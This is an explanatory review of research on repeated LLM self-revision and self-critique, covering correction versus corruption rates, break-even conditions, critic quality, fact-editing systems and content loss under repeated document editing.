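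Models also repeat themselves when asked to change a program every round. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to alter a small program for steering an agent around a grid, 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid result. In 71 per cent of the 150 runs, which used 50 wordings of the request, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. Random mutation under the same conditions produced about 270. Most of the variation was in details, such as replacing "left" with "right" in the same structure, and in 87 per cent of runs the model used fewer than 20 structures. Some runs ended up alternating between two programs.

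In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rewrite one sentence about music 50 times in each of two runs that differed only in the instruction. When the instruction was to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly, the model made small changes, and the similarity in meaning to the original levelled off at about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the instruction was to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, the output never settled, and the similarity stayed mostly below 0.2. With one sentence and one small model, this is more an illustration than a test, but it hints at a problem with short experiments. By one of the paper's three thresholds, the "more natural" run stayed in one region of meaning until round 18 and then moved to another, where it remained,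 so researchers who stopped after ten rounds would have seen only the first region.

The distinction between improving and rewording does not explain all of the results. Wang and colleagues also tried the prompt "Please polish the following text", and it scored 0.86, higher than paraphrasing did on the same paragraphs. Some of that score may come from text that had stopped changing. The prompt's wording may also matter, since unlike the prompt for the abstracts, it did not include permission to leave good sentences as they were. The Java renaming is a clearer exception. Even when asked to improve the names, a model can always suggest another if a variable has three equally good ones.

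The prompt's wording and the choice of model also have effects that are hard to predict. In Gurkan and colleagues' experiment, a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 269 distinct programs on average, about as many as random mutation, while a request for "a small mutation" produced 52. Some prompts that looked nearly synonymous gave very different results. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs in a run, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301. Gurkan and colleagues compared two models with reasoning on and off, and both produced more variety with it on, although each model ran only once per prompt. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts with reasoning off, so their results may not apply to a model that reasons before it edits.

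### Vague and targeted instructions

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared vague instructions ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it") with targeted ones. Four models each wrote twelve successive versions of 50 research ideas, 50 data-analysis programs and solutions to 50 hard mathematics problems. From the second version on, the prompt contained the model's previous output and the instruction, but not the original task.

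Code degraded the most. The stronger models' pass rates were highest on the first draft, at up to 90 per cent, and often fell to nearly zero by the fourth version. This happened with both the vague instructions and the targeted one to make the code faster. The code also grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4's programs ended up with about 44 times as many lines under "make it better" and 14 times as many under the request for speed.

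These results look incompatible with the Java study, where each round of rewriting reduced test passes by less than 1 per cent. The models differ, but I think the information they were given explains more of the gap.

A Java file is self-contained, but these programs had to fit a surrounding context that the model could no longer read after the first draft. A rewrite that renamed a function or changed the expected output could fail the tests even if the code made sense on its own.

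The targeted instructions worked on ideas, but sometimes went too far. When asked to make an idea about ocean currents "more novel and surprising", Claude moved from swarms of tiny sensors to quantum-entangled organisms by the third version, and to the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography by the twelfth. By the third version, the originality score from a Gemini model had risen from 6 to 9 out of 10, and the feasibility score had fallen from 5 to 1. Neither score changed after that, although the text kept changing. When the instruction was to be more practical, Claude's ideas scored close to full marks for clarity and feasibility by the eighth version.

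Mathematics was the only domain where late rounds helped much. When asked to elaborate on each step, Claude ended with 76 per cent of its answers correct and the small Llama 3.1 8B model with 82 per cent. When asked for an alternative method, models often stayed below 20 per cent. Llama's result under the vague instructions varied with the wording, from about 44 per cent for "make it better" to 34 per cent for "improve" and at most 16 per cent for "refine".

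Writing out the steps may expose an error that polishing leaves in place. The size of Llama's gain should still be treated with caution, because its first answers were right only 7 per cent of the time across all instructions and it could not reread the problem. Gemini graded the answers against a key and saw all twelve attempts. It gave Llama's reasoning an average of 3.7 out of 10 at the end, so many of the correct answers probably rested on poor arguments.

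### What a fixed point shows

A fixed point means that a particular model has no more edits to make under a particular instruction. A different instruction may produce more edits. GPT-5.1 nearly stopped changing the Java files when asked for readability in general, but it kept changing names when asked to pay attention to them.

Stability is not evidence that the content is correct. One of Javaji and colleagues' problems in effect links any two numbers from 1 to n that add up to a square, and asks for the smallest n at which all the numbers are connected. The answer is 14. Told to keep improving its solution, Claude gave wrong answers in the first two versions and the right one in versions three to six, then switched to 15 and kept that answer through the last six versions.

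Small edits can also do damage. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" of water to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit makes a correct claim false. The change takes five character substitutions, which in a 1,500-character abstract is a Δ of 0.003, well within the limit for an approximate fixed point. According to the paper, an editor might also notice the mismatch and rewrite the surrounding passage to agree with the new claim. The text would then be consistent as well as stable, which would make the error harder to catch.

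Errors in the first draft are even more likely to survive. The prompt for the ICML abstracts required GPT-5.5 to preserve every result and number. If an original abstract reported 91 per cent where the experiment had found 19, a model that followed the prompt perfectly would keep the 91 for all ten rounds, and a judge comparing the versions with one another would have no reason to lower the score.

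## When does critique correct more answers than it spoils?

A model that polishes a text can leave a wrong result in place indefinitely. Critiquing an answer may lead a model to reject a wrong result and try again, but it may also lead it to reject a right one. When the correct answers are known, researchers can count both effects by grading every answer before and after a round of critique.

### The break-even condition

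Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right before a round and p₁ the share that are right after it. The correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that the round makes right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Wrong answers make up 1 − p₀ of the total, so the round gains (1 − p₀)c and loses p₀γ:

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

Accuracy rises if the gain is larger than the loss, which means

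c > γ · p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)

Reitich (2026, *Correction and Corruption*) and Liu and Meng (2026, *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*) arrived at this condition independently. Liu and Meng use it to decide when to stop a loop, running another round only while the condition holds. Applying this rule requires a sample of questions with known answers, because neither c nor γ can be measured without them.

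The equation only counts right and wrong answers, so it holds for any model and any kind of critique. The condition becomes much stricter as the starting accuracy rises, because the factor p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀) grows from 3 at 75 per cent accuracy to 19 at 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, a round that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 1,220 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly. When it reconsidered its answers, it corrected 27 of the 99 wrong ones and spoiled 31 of the right ones, so its accuracy fell slightly even though it was over ten times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Zhang capped the length of the model's reasoning, and about half of the first attempts hit the cap, so the rates may differ in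 normal use.

Most older studies reported only the accuracy before and after critique. In an influential 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own work. Reitich calculated from these totals that GPT-4 corrected between none and all of its nine wrong answers and spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones. Its correction rate could therefore have been anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

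Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which they used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising correct answers, and the score rose to 195. Since GPT-4 could not spoil any answers in this version, it must have corrected exactly four. In the ordinary version, GPT-4 lacked only the key's information about which answers to leave alone.

Critique can also spoil many correct answers even when the overall score rises sharply. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent on the same kind of problem, although it spoiled 44 of the 230 answers it had first got right. The starting score is suspiciously low for this model, so some of the 381 "corrections" may be answers that the grading program could read only the second time.

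### What happens over many rounds

If c and γ stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches a limit:

p* = c ÷ (c + γ)

This is the level at which gains and losses cancel. After t rounds,

p(t) = p* + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ · (p₀ − p*)

so the distance from the limit shrinks by the same factor each time. The starting accuracy affects the path but not the limit, and a round helps only if accuracy is below the limit when the round begins.

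Suppose c is 0.20 and γ is 0.02. The limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.22, or 90.9 per cent:

| Round | Accuracy from a 75% start | Accuracy from a 95% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 78.5 | 94.1 |
| 5 | 86.3 | 92.1 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 91.3 |
| Limit | 90.9 | 90.9 |

The same critic improves one set of answers and damages the other.

Individual answers keep changing after the average has settled. Of 1,000 answers at the limit, about 909 are right, and each further round spoils about 18 of these and corrects about 18 of the wrong ones. Over ten rounds, a right answer has an 18 per cent chance of going wrong at least once. The steady score makes the loop look converged, but which users get a right answer still depends on the round in which it stops.

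Accuracy can also oscillate, because each round overshoots the limit when c + γ is above 1. In the extreme case, a model answering yes-or-no questions changes its answer every time it is asked to reconsider. Both rates are then 1, so 70 per cent accuracy becomes 30 per cent, then 70 again, and keeps alternating with each further round.

If the critic never makes a right answer wrong, γ is zero and the limit on accuracy is 100 per cent. This case is the earlier model of repeated attempts with a constant chance of success, and it requires a perfect checker.

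### Why the rates are unlikely to stay constant

The best evidence for constant rates comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They derived the same limit and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions. The models answered each question, then answered it again for five rounds, seeing only their latest answer each time. Rates measured in a single round closely predicted later accuracy. Artificially changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy, as the formula predicts.

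For a single question, constant rates are plausible in this set-up, because the model has no record of earlier rounds. Assuming constant rates for a whole test is less safe. Suppose half the questions are easy, with c = 0.50 and γ = 0.01, and half are hard, with both rates at 0.05. The first answers are right for 90 per cent of the easy questions and 40 per cent of the hard ones, so overall accuracy is 65 per cent. Across all the questions, the first-round rates are c = 0.114 and γ = 0.022. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would approach 84 per cent. It instead approaches 74 per cent, because accuracy levels off at 98 per cent on the easy questions and 50 per cent on the hard ones.

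The same kind of error appears in real data. Reitich measured how much accuracy Llama 3.2 and Mistral gained or lost on arithmetic problems of five complexity levels when each had the other's solution. When Mistral used Llama's solutions, one pair of rates for all five levels predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of about 0.8 points, provided the mix of levels stayed the same. The average error was 7.1 points for sets containing only one level, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

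The loop itself can also change these rates. Wu and colleagues' repairs became much less successful over five rounds, as the section on termination described. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models checking their own work become worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop, though overall they fix more answers than they break. Selection may partly explain this. An answer leaves such a loop once the model accepts it, so many of the right answers that remain are ones the model has already misjudged.

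Stronger models may have lower correction rates as well as a higher break-even point. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposes that their errors are "deeper" and harder to correct than the shallow errors of weaker models. If so, a loop that raised an older model's accuracy could lower that of a stronger successor, even if the successor is no more likely to spoil a right answer.

### The same model with different help

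A correction rate describes a whole procedure. It depends on the questions, the prompt and whatever else the model has in front of it. Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral solve the same 500 arithmetic problems on their own, and then solve them again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt:

| | Llama 3.2 with Mistral's solution | Mistral with Llama 3.2's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 419 of 500 | 173 of 500 |
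| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
| Right answers spoiled | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Right after | 337 of 500 | 426 of 500 |

Llama started with only 81 wrong answers, so correcting all of them would not have made up for the 114 right answers it spoiled. Mistral finished slightly above Llama's unaided score, and a good part of its gain probably came from copying. Neither model received a critique in this test, but a critique from a weaker model could mislead in much the same way.

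Adding material to the prompt also did harm in programming. Reitich took 357 short Python programs that Llama 3.2 had written and that passed their tests, and asked Llama to revise them. Revision broke 28. When the prompt also contained material that Mistral had written to help with the task, revision broke 100. Of the 357 programs, 83 broke only with Mistral's material and 11 broke only without it.

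This test doesn't show whether the helper material helped overall, because it left out programs that failed at the start. The original set had 960 tasks, so 603 programs had failed. To offset the 72 additional breakages, the helper material would have had to produce at least 72 additional fixes among those 603 programs, or about 12 per cent. That is possible, but it would be much harder for a stronger model with few failing programs. A later section covers how often repairs damage working code in larger projects.

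The order of the options also matters. In another of Reitich's tests, Llama wrote four answers to each of 200 problems and a Qwen model picked one. When the original answer was always first in the list, Qwen rarely abandoned it if it was right, and the estimated corruption rate was 1.7 per cent. After Reitich shuffled the list, the corruption rate rose to 8.4 per cent and the correction rate rose from 25.5 to 34.9 per cent. The low corruption rate in the unshuffled test was therefore partly due to Qwen's tendency to choose the first option.

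The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five instructions for reconsidering an answer on 11 models, using yes-or-no questions about short passages. All five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral instruction did the least damage, and pressing the model to switch spoiled more additional answers than it corrected. Every change to a yes-or-no answer either corrects or spoils it, so a model that starts at 80 per cent accuracy must be more than four times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one for reconsidering to raise its accuracy.

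### How right answers get spoiled

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction on university-level materials science in *MatSciBench*. They used five models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering. Each model answered 1,025 text questions, looked for problems in its answers and revised them. Together, the models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. The published accuracies imply that c was about 14 per cent and γ about 10 per cent, so critique of this quality would help only if the starting accuracy were below 58 per cent, and it was about 67 per cent.

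In 70 per cent of the spoiled answers, the model had "fixed" a fault that did not exist. Changes to rounding or precision spoiled another 9 per cent. More than half of the answers that stayed wrong were unchanged. The losses were largest on easy questions, at 2.6 points, and smallest on hard ones, at 1.1. This fits the break-even condition, because easy questions give the model more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

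A separate reviewer might find fewer imaginary faults. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once. Gemini reviewed its own solutions in one condition, and gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model from OpenAI, reviewed them in another.

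| | Gemini reviewing itself | gpt-oss-20b reviewing Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Rejected wrong answers that Gemini changed | 32 of 41 | 24 of 27 |
| Changed answers that became right | 9 of 32 | 12 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Final score | 58 | 64 |

The correction rate is the product of the first three rows. Self-review scored highest in the first row because it rejected most wrong answers, but Gemini then did not act on some of the criticism and usually replaced one wrong answer with another. The correction rate was therefore 19 per cent with self-review, against 25 per cent with the outside reviewer.

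The low number of spoiled answers under self-review is also misleading. Gemini wrongly rejected 18 of its right answers but left 15 of them unchanged when revising. The three it changed all became wrong. With the same reviewer, a repairer that followed instructions more faithfully would spoil more right answers. If Gemini had acted on all 18 rejections and spoiled all 18 answers, the final score would have been 43, well below the score with no review.

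The trial was small, so the difference between the two reviewers could be due to chance, although the outside reviewer's 12-point gain is unlikely to be. 16 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which may have reduced its false rejections. A third reviewer, the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, rejected only two solutions and changed no final answers, but doubled the cost.

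There is also evidence that models are less likely to correct an error in their own reply than the same error in a user's message. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted identical errors in both places and tested 14open models without reasoning training. The "blind spot" averaged 64.5 per cent, meaning a model was about a third as likely to reach the right answer when the error was in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent. Tsui attributes the problem to training data that contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake midway.

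These results conflict less than they seem to. Tsui's models had to interrupt their own reply, whereas a check-and-repair loop usually gives the model the draft as new material to judge. That may be why Gemini readily found fault with its own solutions. The blind spot also explains only a small part of real failures. When Tsui moved errors that models had made and missed into the user's message, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. Every item in the main test contains an error, so a high score is no evidence that a model would leave right answers alone.

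### Tasks where checking is easy

The case for critique depends on checking being easier than solving. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) gives the model an answer along with the question, even a random one, and has it check that answer before working out its own. Zhang, Jia and colleagues argue that the advantage often disappears in materials science, because checking a solution takes nearly as much knowledge and care as producing it.

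Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, compared tasks that differ in this respect. Their easiest task to check was satisfiability, because anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting its values into the constraints. The other tests were BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge. The models had no tools or outside feedback. The published shares give these rates for Claude Haiku 4.5:

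| Task | Accuracy before | c | γ | Accuracy after | c ÷ (c + γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 75.6 | 74% | 0% | 93.6 | 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8 | 14% | 24% | 31.9 | 37 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 | 20% | 38% | 34.5 | 34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 12% | 77% | 13.5 | 14 |

The last row shows that a rise in accuracy can mean little. Claude spoiled more than three quarters of its right answers, but its score still rose because it had so few to lose. Only 11 per cent of its initial answers to the multiple-choice questions were right, and most of those were probably guesses, which the critique replaced with other guesses. The rise is also small enough to be due to chance.

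All five models tested improved clearly on satisfiability problems. Within BBEH, tasks whose answers were easier to verify tended to gain more from self-correction (a rank correlation of 0.65), although the verifiability ratings came from two language models.

A model with a high starting score can still improve. On the open BBEH questions, Gemini 3 Pro went from 80.9 to 82.3 per cent. It corrected only 9 per cent of its wrong answers but spoiled just 0.5 per cent of its right ones. As their accuracy rises, newer models will also need a correction rate far above their corruption rate. At 98 per cent accuracy, it has to be more than 49 times as high for the score to improve.

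Tools can make checking easier where substitution is not enough. *AMTFV* (2026) describes a system that uses mathematical tools to verify a model's answers. Across seven models and 170 problems, it corrected 18.4 per cent of wrong answers and spoiled 2.8 per cent of right ones. One rival method corrected 9.4 per cent and spoiled 3.7 per cent, and another corrected 12.2 per cent and spoiled 4.2 per cent. By the break-even condition, the tool-based system helps when starting accuracy is below about 87 per cent, compared with about 72 per cent for the first rival and 74 per cent for the second.

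With no such tool, a pipeline can try to predict which answers are worth revising. In Zhang's tests of 29 open models on three tasks, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task combinations. Zhang trained a filter to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. For a small Qwen model on the yes-or-no questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while using the filter raised it to 86.0. For a Qwen coding model on questions about cause and effect, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but using the filter eliminated all of that gain. Zhang treats the filter results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every filter was tested on fresh questions.

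### Is better feedback enough?

In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues identified generating reliable feedback as the bottleneck. On that view, a perfect critic would solve the problem.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested a nearly perfect critic. Whenever a model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. The researchers masked the correct answer in the feedback. The answering model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt. Correct answers left the loop at once, so the corruption rate was zero by design.

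Good feedback helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. But all the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On the competition problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of that level.

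With γ at zero, any constant correction rate would eventually bring accuracy to 100 per cent. At c = 0.20, only 11 per cent of the errors would remain after ten rounds. The plateau is therefore further evidence that the correction rate falls, and here feedback quality explains only part of the fall. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 never fixed. Depending on the test, it classed 63 to 100 per cent of them as failures to use clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to one or two options after being told these were wrong.

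Confidence was the best predictor of this resistance. The researchers measured it by sampling 50 answers to the same question and feedback and checking how far they agreed. Models fixed almost none of their errors over the whole run when nearly all the answers agreed, but fixed 40 to 80 per cent when the answers varied widely. Asking a model whether it had understood was useless, because models answered yes more than 95 per cent of the time and then repeated the mistake.

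Raising the temperature each round made little difference on its own. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, although accuracy still fell short. Discarding earlier answers is safe in this experiment because they have already failed to match the answer key. If a loop's checker makes mistakes, a single false rejection could permanently exclude the right answer.

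## What happens to prose revised to satisfy a critic or a list of rules?

One revision of a report or a chatbot's reply can fix some failures and introduce others, because the text has to meet many requirements at once. A mathematics answer is only right or wrong. The correction and corruption rates still apply to prose if they are measured per requirement instead of per answer.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness in Constitutional AI

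Bai and colleagues took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered each prompt, then went through four rounds of criticising its answer and rewriting it to remove the harm. Each round used one of 16 principles, drawn at random.

Preference models, which predict how people would rate a reply, then scored every version. Harmlessness rose with each revision, while helpfulness fell. When Bai and colleagues read samples, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warn that high preference scores are less reliable.

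The fall in helpfulness may be intended. In the wifi example, the first reply recommended an app and the revision advised against hacking, so any measure of helpfulness should drop. The scores don't show how much of the fall is intended and how much comes from losing harmless, useful content.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made no noticeable difference. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the instruction to remove harm rather than from the critique.

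### Correcting facts against sources

Factual correction gives the reviser outside evidence. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) used a model to turn a passage into questions, then searched the web for an answer to each. For each piece of evidence, one model call checked whether the passage conflicted with it, and if so, another edited the passage. The system rejected any edit that changed more than 50 characters or more than half the passage's length.

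Human raters judged what share of the sentences the evidence fully supported, and whether the revision kept the original intent. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor, on the same passages:

| Passages (all figures in per cent) | Supported before | Supported after RARR | Intent kept by RARR | Supported after EFEC | Intent kept by EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
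| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 51.7 | 6.0 |
| Dialogue replies | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 |

EFEC scored higher on support largely by cutting. It often reduced a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than four. RARR changed only 10 to 20 per cent of the text. Full support does not require large cuts, however. When the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything, they kept 88 per cent of the text.

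RARR did add false claims. A passage correctly stated that a police drama had aired on NBC from 1988, and RARR changed the channel to MeTV because it had found a page advertising reruns. Elsewhere it corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand. PaLM, a Google model, had written these passages, and RARR also used it for checking and editing. After revision, PaLM could extract the right answer from the factual passages about 5 per cent more often, but its accuracy on the reasoning chains fell by up to 2.6 per cent.

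The check for disagreement prevented some of these errors. Without it, the editor changed a correct statement about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef because a page on invasive species mentioned ballast water. RARR always ends because it goes through a fixed list of evidence once, but this also means it never checks whether a later edit has undone an earlier one.

More recently, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, to revise their reports. When the agents were asked to add one missing point, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for OpenAI's agent and by 4 to 6 for DR Tulu, an open agent. Perplexity's agent, told only to reflect on its report and revise it, returned a report with no citations 68 per cent of the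 time. Claims without supporting citations may still be true, but readers can't check them from the report.

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested facts more directly, using criteria that experts had written for 50 research tasks. A model described the gaps in each report's research without listing the failed criteria, and the agent then revised the report. Across three agents, the revisions met 28 to 33 per cent of the factual criteria that the first drafts had failed, but failed 16 to 20 per cent of those the first drafts had met. Some of these new failures were omissions and others were errors. One revised report on the exchange operator CME Group replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million note from its list of the company's debts.

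### Requirements that break one another

The bridge summary alternated because the fix for its length removed a fact. Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect in long reports. They checked each report against a list of content criteria, then asked the agent either to cover one missing criterion or to change the format, for example by adding bullet points. The agents did what the feedback asked in more than 90 per cent of cases. But coverage got worse on an average of 31 per cent of the criteria the report had previously covered after a request for content, and on 21 per cent after a request about format alone, which should have left the content intact.

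Some of this damage comes from revision itself. When the agents were told only to reflect and revise, they still damaged about 13 per cent of the covered criteria. A language model judged coverage, so some of the apparent damage may be noise in the judging.

Earlier fixes did not reliably last either. Perplexity's agent met 90 per cent of the requests in its first revision, but its fourth version met only 66 per cent of all the requests made so far, even though the prompt still contained the earlier feedback.

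In Sabharwal and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash revised its reports without outside feedback. It fixed 199 of about 760 failed criteria (26 per cent) but broke 198 of the 1,238 it had met (16 per cent), so the total number met barely changed.

Guided feedback helped all three agents the first time. In the second guided round, GPT-4.1 fixed 219 criteria and broke 281, while DeepSeek fixed 197 and broke 123. The difference seems to lie in how much each agent kept:

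| Second guided round | Five-word sequences kept | Citations kept | Met criteria broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 27% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.6% | 37% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.7% | 54% | 9.0% |

Three models are too few to establish a cause, and DeepSeek also used far more computing. Still, we would expect this pattern, because the framework they all ran in plans, searches and writes the report from scratch every round. Each round can therefore break any requirement the previous draft met, whereas a repair in Moser and Tardos's procedure redraws only the variables of the failing constraint.

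Reporting several failures at once also seems to work better. Chen and colleagues found that agents given more missing criteria in one message covered more of them and damaged less of the rest. This may partly explain why their results differ from those of Sabharwal and colleagues. With the same framework and GPT-4.1-mini as the main model, a request for one addition damaged 39 per cent of the covered criteria in Chen and colleagues' test, while broad guidance broke 15 per cent in Sabharwal and colleagues'. The rates are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues also count a fall from full to partial coverage as damage.

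Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. Without them, revising in response to content requests damaged OpenAI's reports on 30 per cent of the criteria they had covered. Turning the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan cut this to 16 per cent, and giving the revision to a separate model with a search tool cut it to 11 per cent. But with the separate model, the share of claims supported by their citations fell by 30 percentage points, compared with 22 when the agent revised its own report without help.

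Another approach is to deal with conflicts before anything is written. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sorts problem pairs of constraints into those that a model treats as contradictory and those that it fails to connect, and so tends to overlook one of them. It then adds a sentence to the instruction for each pair. For the bridge summary, that sentence might say to shorten each of the five facts so that they all fit within the limit. This could prevent some alternation.

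### Content lost under repeated editing

Even an editor that follows every instruction may slowly damage the rest of a document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured such damage with edits that can be undone. A model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by category, then merge them back in date order. A perfect editor would restore the original, so any difference in content is damage. They wrote a program for each of 52 kinds of document to compare the content while ignoring harmless changes, such as 0.2 kg in place of 200 g.

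Each run chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives the average similarity to the original, out of 100:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost 1.3 to 2.1 points per edit over the first ten edits and 0.6 to 0.8 per edit over the next ten. Scores were still falling after 100 edits, when GPT 5.4 was at 58.7. GPT-4o is only 16 months older than GPT 5.4, so models available now probably do better than any of these.

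Most of the damage came from rare, large losses, although the averages suggest a steady decline. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. With Gemini, 62 per cent of the runs completed all 20 edits without a loss of that size. Nearly perfect results after a few test rounds may therefore mean only that a large loss has not happened yet.

Longer documents degraded more. Each extra 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after twenty. Giving the models tools to edit files and run code made the results slightly worse, although Laban and colleagues used only a basic set-up.

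Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted content that was still there. A checker that counts sections or looks for the word "cost" would catch a deletion, but would pass a summary in which £2.4 million had become £4.2 million.

These runs had no checker, and splitting and merging a whole document is harder than most repairs. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, but gives no figures for the reduction. It puts the loss for Python code below 1 per cent. The researchers running the benchmark know that the document should return to its original state, but a verification loop for prose would have to distinguish damage from requested changes.

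### Reviewing in a fresh session

A critic that shares a conversation with the writer may defend the draft instead of examining it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, proposes opening a new session and showing the reviewer only the finished text. Song planted five errors in each of 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in four ways. F1 combines the share of findings that were correct with the share of planted errors found:

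| Review | Findings per text | Planted errors found, of 5 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1 |
| New session, text and original request | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7 |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single review in the old session could easily be chance. Song withdrew stronger claims made in an earlier version of the paper after finding that the advantage came from one of three runs, and excluded another run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the reviews in the new sessions were in English and those in the old ones were in Korean.

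The bigger problem for a repair loop is that every method had low precision. About seven in ten of the new session's findings matched no planted error. Some may be real errors that nobody planted, or planted errors that the scoring program failed to match. But a repairer that acted on every finding would make about three changes per text that fix no known error, and each change could introduce a new one.

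### Critics that always find a fault

In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues prompted the model to identify specific ways in which its reply was harmful. A model that follows this instruction has to name some harm, even in a harmless reply. The loop ended only because they had fixed the number of rounds at four. Chen and colleagues likewise instructed a model to reflect and revise, without the option of keeping a report that was already good enough. Over several rounds, both coverage and citation support fell.

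RARR allowed its critic to find no disagreement, in which case the editor changed nothing. RARR left 90 per cent of the factual passages unchanged when the evidence already supported nearly all of their content. Song's prompt also allowed the reviewer to return an empty list, but every text in the experiment contained errors, so the results don't show how often the reviewer would do this for a text without errors.

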